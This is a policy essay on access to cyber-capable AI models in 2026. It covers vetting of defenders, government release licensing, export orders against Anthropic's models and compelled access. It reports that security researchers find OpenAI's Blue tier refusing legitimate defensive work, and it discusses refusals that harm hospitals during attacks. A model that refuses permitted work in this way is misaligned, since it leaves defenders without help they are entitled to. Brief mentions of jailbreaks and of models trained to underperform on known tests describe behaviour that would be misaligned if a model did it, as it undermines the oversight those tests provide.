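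An insider has a valid account and a real job at the hospital, and may work from an approved address. The clearest sign of misuse is a target outside any project the hospital has assigned. The developer may not know the assignments, so the hospital has to review its own logs. For exploit work, the hospital can require a second employee to approve the target before the model starts.

Large firms tend to gain access before small hospitals and independent researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April. Eight were large banks or other financial firms, most of the rest sold technology or security services, and none was a hospital. It makes sense to start with such firms because they are easy to identify and protect millions of customers. But they also have more staff to complete the application, and organisations can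 turn to an OpenAI account team when something fails, while individuals have to rely on support staff who cannot change the result.

OpenAI has opened two other routes for small organisations. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that since June vetted security vendors have been able to use OpenAI's models in services for their customers. A hospital can benefit from this without being admitted itself, though it depends on the vendor's prices and priorities. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups that include local governments, critical-infrastructure operators and nonprofits. They can register their interest, but this does not yet give them access. OpenAI could help show whether these measures work by publishing approval rates and waiting times by size of organisation.

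Applicants may also be excluded because of where they live. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI cannot approve accounts from regions it does not serve. In April it began briefing Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States as members of the Five Eyes, to get them vetted for access. Sanctions or unreliable identity documents may justify some exclusions. But excluding a country denies access to its hospitals, which may run the same software as a hospital in London, and a gang there can get around the exclusion by buying a stolen account registered elsewhere.

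A developer that uses passports to enforce a rule about location can end up restricting access by nationality. A nurse's foreign passport is very little help in deciding whether a British hospital should have access. If refusal rates differ sharply by nationality among applicants from the same kind of organisation, the developer should find out whether its document checks are the cause.

### The complaint about Daybreak Blue

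Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's August test showed that Blue members still get many refusals on advanced requests. When OpenAI later added GPT-6 Astra to its products, Blue members got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna but still faced the standard safeguards on Astra.

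Refusals can do the most harm during an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July break-in (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). He thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap, but it does so only for organisations that joined before an attack, because a hospital whose systems are failing cannot wait for somebody to check its documents. A developer could give short-lived, closely supervised emergency access to victims that a national response team has confirmed.

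OpenAI says that Blue suits most defenders, that teams doing exploit work can request Red, and that it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. The option to request Red helps penetration testers but not researchers whose requests OpenAI has refused, and OpenAI has given no date for the change to Astra.

The researchers have a strong case where an open-weight model can already do the task. If GLM-5.3 can turn a public Firefox patch into an exploit, refusing a vetted researcher does not stop a gang from getting one. Their case is weaker for attacks that only the strongest closed models can complete, because a gang with an open-weight model cannot carry those out. Defenders can download the same open models, so they are not strictly worse equipped than attackers, though a hospital may lack the hardware or permission to run one. OpenAI could settle many of these disputes by running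 the refused tasks on the best open-weight model. If that model completes them cheaply, Blue members should be allowed to do the same work.

### What fair procedure would require

Applicants need to know the entry requirements before they apply. OpenAI publishes a good deal about plans and hardware keys, but a hospital also needs to know what evidence of purpose is sufficient and how the company ranks applicants when places are limited. The developer should state in its criteria that buying its other products does not give an applicant priority. Since OpenAI asks about an applicant's relationship with the company on its form, it would help if it explained how it uses the answer.

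The developer should give a refused applicant a reason they can act on, such as an expired document, an employer it could not confirm, or proposed work that belongs in another tier. It need not reveal a signal that would help a gang disguise its next application. When it must withhold details, it can still give the general reason and show the full file to an independent reviewer.

Deadlines matter because the head start is short. A developer might correct document errors within two working days and decide ordinary applications within ten, with a named person responsible for overdue cases. If it suspects a thief is using an account, it should cut off access at once and review the decision the next day. A lapsed subscription is less urgent, so a grace period of a few weeks would do no harm if the account is otherwise secure.

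Someone other than the seller should do the review, because the applicant may be a competitor and a team is badly placed to find its own mistakes. The American rules on samples of restricted medicines already leave the safety judgement to a public regulator for that reason. Several AI developers could pay for a joint panel of security specialists who serve fixed terms, and no company would have a say over individual cases. A body that already knows the sector, such as a health service's security centre, could confirm that a hospital is genuine.

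Appeals can also let in malicious users. Suppose that all the refused applicants in the first row of the table appeal, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals but also admits 10% of the malicious applicants. The appeals then give access to 3,996 legitimate users and nine or ten more malicious ones, roughly tripling the number of malicious users with access. A reviewer should therefore ask for new evidence, such as a call to the employer or a signed authorisation from the system's owner, rather than judge the same documents more leniently. The reviewer could also grant access to Blue when the evidence is too weak for Red, or restrict the hospital to its own registered systems until it has a longer record.

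## Requiring government permission before release

A developer that vets its own users also decides how much risk other people bear. Those people, such as the patients of a hospital that a gang might attack, did not choose the developer and have no say in its decisions. A release licence gives the decision to a public authority. No American law required such a licence in 2026, but for a few weeks that summer Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest models from the public until the government agreed to their release.

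### What a licence has to settle

The answers in this table are examples for the flaw-finding model. No country has adopted them as a scheme.

| The law must settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which models need a licence | Any model that completes a listed task, such as taking over a simulated company network |
| Who tests | A public laboratory, with safeguards on and off |
| What standard applies | The public version gives a working exploit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
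| Who bears the burden of proof | The developer |
| When the authority must decide | Within 30 days, with written reasons for a refusal |
| What conditions it may set | Exploit work for vetted users only; prompt reports of misuse |
| Who hears an appeal | A court or independent panel, within two weeks |
| When it may revoke the licence | When new evidence shows that the model no longer meets the standard |

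It is hard to define which models should require permission. In 2023 many policymakers favoured a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. President Biden's executive order that year required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. Testing models directly for dangerous capabilities avoids that problem, but developers learn the results late and the tests must get harder as models improve.

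Developers need to know in advance what will trigger a review, even if the government keeps the test questions secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls on encryption, which used published key lengths while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of capabilities that would trigger a review.

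The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the tests are inconclusive. After 1,000 failed attempts to get an exploit from the public version, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, three times the limit in the table. If the developer has to prove that the rate is below 0.1%, it must keep testing until it has about 3,000 failures in a row. If the authority has to prove that the rate is above 0.1%, these results don't let it do so, and the release goes ahead.

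The law must also specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as refusal would let the authority block a model by doing nothing, while treating it as approval would let dangerous models through if the authority were understaffed. The workload could be heavy. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 within 144 days in 2026. A laboratory that spent 30 days on each, one after another, would need 150 days for OpenAI alone. The law therefore has to define which updates count as a new model.

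Revocation does little once the weights are public, so an authority would need stronger evidence of safety before it licensed their publication.

### The proposals of 2023

Researchers and senators had proposed licences three years earlier. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models spread quickly. They called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. Licences were one enforcement option they considered.

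That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents, and the oversight body could audit the companies. Congress did not enact the framework.

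Critics feared that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and OpenAI could afford lawyers and testers that a start-up could not. Developers also had little idea from the word "sophisticated" who would need a licence. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a finished product, because its developer cannot foresee every use. He thought controls on releasing models would concentrate power in a few companies and shut out independent researchers.

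These objections apply to any licence, but their strength depends on its design. A high threshold exempts most start-ups and university laboratories, but not someone who wants to publish the weights of a very capable model, so Howard's objection is strongest in that case.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified and cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous solely in biology would fall outside the order.

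The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Many news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described this period as 30 days before public release. But the law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows a period of partner access, so the public may wait well over 30 days. Fenwick adds that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days.

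Government review before release also delays trusted defenders' access to the model. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model 180 days after the developer finishes its own, and defenders again fix half the remaining flaws every 60 days. If defenders start immediately, they fix 87.5% of the flaws before the rival's release. If they wait for the government to take its full 30 days, they fix 82%. If the rival's release is 60 days away, the same wait reduces the share from 50% to 29%. The government may use that month to protect its own systems, but it could do so while the first outside defenders are also working.

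Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that this rules out an "FDA for AI", while the same section creates the benchmark that a mandatory system would need. The disclaimer prevents an agency from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but does not prohibit a restriction under another law. Section 5 preserves the agencies' existing legal powers and denies private parties any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue for a breach of section 3(c) alone.

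The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary system. Ten days after the order, the government showed what it could do in that case.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, just after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needed an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered transfers of either model to any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter.

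Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to S&P Global (2026). American hospitals therefore also lost a code-checking tool, even though the rule was about foreigners.

Government officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would let unapproved users reach Fable's cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

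Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not "a phone call". He was responding to a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to judge whether the jailbreak justified a shutdown. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which gave people reason to suspect retaliation but did not prove it.

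Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and by what criteria. A licensing law would have settled most of these questions in advance.

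Commerce restored access in stages. Its letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named entities without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and releases, but gave no details. A second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

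Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June that year, so the order could not stop a gang from downloading that model. The shutdown may still have kept the closed models' stronger capabilities from attackers. But if the jailbreak was the only problem, Anthropic could have disabled Fable's cyber functions while it repaired the safeguards and kept the model available for other uses.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

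OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

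OpenAI agreed to the delay, but two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to a competitor that did not. Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result a licensing regime in all but name. The think tank is liberal and often criticizes Trump, but Dean Ball, who served in his White House, reached the same conclusion. The description fits June and July well but is harder to apply to later releases, because outsiders do not know whether the government could still have refused permission.

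The agencies finished their framework by the deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they could not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these included most open-source developers. The 2023 fear that licensing would favour incumbents had partly come true, although the first company to lose its product was an incumbent.

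In September CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the framework did not require anyone to publish the results. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who could read it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

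Some secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed report of a dangerous result might help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for approval. The government could publish those, along with its deadlines and the number of models it had held back, without revealing any tests.

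The administration published a separate, voluntary agreement on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord names no common auditor or test method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the deadlines agreed in December are 31 December 2026 for auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The accord does not make release conditional on any of these measures, so it cannot replace the missing rules on approval.

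### Who would do the testing

When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models and works on standards for them. But under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted.

CAISI has produced useful work. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. But Ball writes in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, late June) that senior officials dismissed a new head of the centre, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. For much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared, the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and could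 not contact other agencies. The evaluations show that some work continued, but a licensing body would not be dependable if its staff could be silenced during a crisis.

Money is another constraint. For 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement alone, up from $122 million. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different years and much wider duties, but it suggests that the government is better equipped to enforce a restriction than to find out whether it is needed. The June order relied on existing appropriations.

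A tester also needs independence from people who want a particular answer. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June restriction and that also promotes American exports. The NSA has its own interest, because an intelligence agency can use unknown flaws as well as report them. A licensing law could give the testing body a fixed budget, allow ministers to dismiss its director only for misconduct, and require it to publish a summary of each decision.

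### Whether the law allows it

The June letter relied on export rules, which raises the question of whether an AI model is exported when someone abroad sends it a prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* challenges the argument that it is. The regulations treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over the weights would probably count as a release, but Fable users receive only answers, not the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

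The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing hosted access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules exclude object code from this kind of export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the chance of that laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make hosted access one.

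The specific legal bases were also a poor fit. One provision concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, but the House members pointed out that this law requires an interagency and public notice process. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the restriction a week later, which may leave a court little to decide.

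A developer would find it hard to challenge such an order under ordinary administrative law. That law usually requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from both provisions. Courts can still consider whether an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, though such a case takes longer than a 19-day shutdown.

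The alternative is to make preclearance mandatory. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that courts would block this unless a statute authorized it. Recent Supreme Court decisions support him. Since 2022 the court has openly required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they are of little use once a model's weights are public.

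Even a statute would have to respect the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that forces someone to get permission before speaking. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the export licensing rules for encryption software on this ground. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 that the rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision.

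Weights are a harder case than source code, because no person can read them to learn an idea. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are not really communications from one human to another, since they may express opinions that nobody at the company holds. Another Lawfare essay treats language models as close to pure speech because developers build them from human expression, and no settled rule decides between the two views.

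*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any licence for weights include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. It required the censor to carry the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period and get a prompt court ruling. The deadline and the prompt ruling would improve any AI licence, but putting the burden of proof on the authority conflicts with the idea that developers should prove their models safe. A law might resolve this by requiring developers to supply the test evidence and the authority to persuade a judge that a refusal is justified.

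### Europe and China

The European Union does not approve AI models before release. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, demand changes, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a structured discussion in which the developer can offer commitments instead. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review these fines.

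A company can read the rules in advance and challenge a fine in court. The weakness is that the Commission acts after a model is on the market. That may be soon enough for a hosted model, because the developer can tighten its filters the same day. A recall order for published weights would bind the developer and companies that host the model in Europe, but it would not remove a copy that a gang had already downloaded.

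China requires a security assessment and registration before a developer offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules mainly govern content and have not stopped developers from publishing weights for the rest of the world. In 2026, however, press reports said Chinese officials were considering limits on exporting the country's best models. The government already requires companies to get permission before exporting certain listed technologies, so it could probably impose such limits without a new law. Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn suggests that no such limit was yet in force for leading models.

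A Chinese limit would make American restrictions more effective, because the leading open-weight alternatives to American models come from China. It would also leave hospitals in other countries dependent on two governments that can each cut off their access. President Macron of France raised the risk of an American cutoff at the G7 summit in June, when he warned about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

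### Approval, audits and a power to stop

One reason to require approval is that a developer that delays a dangerous model loses sales to a rival that does not, while most of the damage from an attack falls on others. An authority can make every company under its control wait until the same safeguards are in place. Anthropic itself said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Transformer says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order arbitrary and too late because it affected customers after launch, without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

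One argument against improvised approval is that governments could abuse it. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that grants early access to one political party's national committee and denies it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret procedure. Another argument is that delaying a release does harm. Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, and that they can improve safeguards only by watching how large numbers of people use a model. The argument about safeguards is weaker for the most dangerous functions, because a single failure can do lasting damage and developers can hire attackers to test filters before release.

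Ball's deeper complaint is that officials did not know what standard they wanted a model to meet, so refusing permission was always their safest choice. He would start by requiring large developers nationwide to publish safety frameworks, as California, New York and Illinois already do. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow them. A federal agency would approve the auditors, much as governments license accountants, and different auditors could specialise in cyber risks, biology or the use of AI to build better AI. He prefers private auditors because they can pay technical experts more than a government can, adapt faster and perhaps win acceptance abroad.

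The government could require certification or reward it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers rather than their individual models. Regulators would then not have to decide whether each update needs a new licence, and the rules would cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

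The June essay discloses that Ball was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from lighter regulation. But he had proposed the core of the plan more than a year earlier, and its merits do not depend on his employer. He concedes that auditors would at first check only whether a company keeps its own promises. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. Companies that choose and pay their auditors may also favour lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. And protection from lawsuits would deny the hospital a remedy in the case at issue here, when a customer uses the model to attack it.

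Audits and approval serve different purposes. Over several months, an auditor inside the company could confirm that account checks, logs and filters work as described, which a 30-day test of a model cannot do. But Ball's scheme doesn't require anyone to stop a dangerous release the day before it happens. Congress could address this gap with a temporary power like the one the Center for American Progress suggests, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. For example, an official might be allowed to stop a release for 14 days on written evidence, but need a judge's approval to extend the delay.

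Such an order should restrict only the dangerous capability. For a hosted model, it could suspend exploit writing while letting the hospital continue to use the model for code review. A developer that wants to publish weights cannot separate these functions as cleanly or undo the release later, so the case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for published weights. However, the government's legal basis for requiring permission is also least secure there under American law.

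## Requiring a developer to give access

A power to stop releases does not help a hospital that a developer has refused to serve. A government would have to require the developer to give the hospital access. In 2026, no American statute gave defenders such as hospitals a right to that access, though several older laws come close. By then, the Pentagon, foreign companies and independent evaluators were all claiming access of some kind.

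### What a government could compel

| The developer must provide | What the hospital gains | What risk it adds | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted service with the usual refusals | Code review, patching and sorting of alerts | Very little, if the public can already buy the service | Yes, by closing the account |
| A hosted service with fewer refusals | Exploits that prove a flaw is real, and penetration tests of its own systems | A thief or dishonest employee can use the account until someone notices | Future use, yes; exploits already written, no |
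| Permission to use patents | Protection from a lawsuit if it builds something similar | Almost none, because patents are public | Yes, by ending the permission |
| Know-how, such as training methods | Help with building a model, if it has the money and staff | Others can build the capability without safeguards | No |
| The weights | The model itself, with no need for the developer | Anyone who copies the file can run it and train away its refusals | No |

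The table lists the items from least to most burdensome for the developer, but that order is a poor guide to how much each would help a hospital. Neither patents nor know-how would give the hospital anything it can run. A rival developer might want know-how more than weights, because a model goes out of date in months and good training methods also improve the next one.

The closest safe equivalent of a compulsory licence is a duty to give customers access to a model that the developer hosts. As with a compulsory licence, the developer can't refuse a customer, such as a hospital, but still gets paid. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can limit the hospital to using the model on the hospital's own systems, and it can close a stolen account the same day. If the duty proves to be a mistake, the legislature can repeal it without anyone having to recover weights.

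Hosting still leaves the hospital dependent on the company that refused it access. Brazil could buy efavirenz from Indian factories without Merck's consent, but only the developer can supply this model. A reluctant developer could provide a slow service or an old version, so the law would have to require the same model, speed and support that other vetted customers get.

Hospitals could also lose access to a model that a developer is required to provide. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export order, according to Mondaq (2026), and a duty to serve hospitals would not have overridden it. A law could at least require developers to give 90 days' notice before retiring a model, and let hospitals switch to an older one in an emergency.

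Hosting also lets the developer see a list of the hospital's unrepaired flaws, which a thief would want and the developer's own security salespeople could use. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, avoids this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects the customer's privacy but prevents the developer from spotting a thief using the account. For a hospital, it would be better to send the alerts to its own security staff and to a national health security centre.

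### Patents and the Defense Production Act

Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code lets the federal government use any patented invention, or authorise a contractor to use it, without asking the owner. The owner can't get a court to stop the use and can only sue for compensation. The government doesn't have to negotiate first, so this is quicker than most compulsory licences.

Section 1498 applies to use "by or for the United States", so it would cover a government-run veterans' hospital but usually not a private hospital. It also covers copyright, though no court has decided whether copyright protects model weights. Either way, the section only excuses the government from liability for using or copying something, and doesn't make a developer run a service or hand over a file. It doesn't cover trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may have to pay for taking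 them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes much closer to requiring access, because Title I lets the president make a company accept an order for the national defence and fill it before other orders. Congress has defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a government lawyer could argue that the Act covers hosted access for hospitals. President Biden used a different part of the Act, on gathering information, to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, according to Lawfare. The law firm Jones Walker describes Title I's power to allocate goods and services as largely untested since the Korean War.

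*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether Title I of the Defense Production Act applies to a model depends on what the government asks for. An order for a service the developer already sells, on its normal terms, is the easiest to defend. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. If the government wants the same model without the usage restrictions, it can say that only the contract changes, while the developer can answer that the restrictions are part of its regular terms. If the government wants the developer to retrain the model to stop refusing, that looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology, but courts might want clearer permission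 from Congress.

No court has decided these questions for a hosted AI model. The hospital's case would be simpler in one respect, because developers already sell vetted defenders a service with fewer refusals. But the hospital would still have to be vetted under an order, because vetting is one of the regular terms. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any later order would need another extension.

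### Competition law

American competition law mostly lets a company choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon gave rivals poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, warning that forced sharing could discourage investment and would leave judges to set prices and terms. In 1985 the Court had ruled against a ski company that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller neighbour, but in *Trinko* it treated that case as close to the limit of what the law forbids.

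An AI developer might resemble the ski company if it had supplied a rival maker of security scanners, then cut the rival off at a loss to itself in order to weaken it. A developer that never gave the hospital access does not resemble the ski company. The hospital would also struggle to show that the refusal harmed competition, because it isn't a competitor.

European law goes further. In the *Magill* case of 1995, three broadcasters refused to let a magazine print their programme listings in one weekly guide. The EU's Court of Justice found the refusal abusive because it blocked a new product that viewers wanted, had no good justification, and kept others out of the market for guides. In the *Bronner* case three years later, the court held that a newspaper publisher did not have to deliver a rival's paper, because the rival had other ways to reach readers. For years, a company that wanted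 access generally had to show that it could not do business without it.

The court relaxed this requirement in February 2025. Google had refused to make an Italian app for finding car-charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that if a dominant company builds a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even when the app could operate without it. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. If the only obstacle is that nobody has built the connection, the company must build one within a reasonable time and may charge for it.

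A model that developers sell through an API somewhat resembles Android Auto, and the security exception would let a developer keep vetting its users. But a model that only a few hundred organisations may use is harder to call an open platform. The rule also applies only to dominant companies, and dominance may be difficult to show when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer strong cyber models. No court has decided whether the 2025 judgment covers a restricted AI model.

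### The Pentagon's demand

The best-known demand for access in 2026 came from an existing customer, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms that permitted offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the California court's order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do.

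On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Some experts called that use of the Act unprecedented, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The court later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

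Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude the company. President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one label as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that one of the two laws concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court therefore did not need to find bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic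 trains the model and can supply updates.

On that reasoning, almost any AI developer could count as a risk, since they all train their models. The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or face the same label (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

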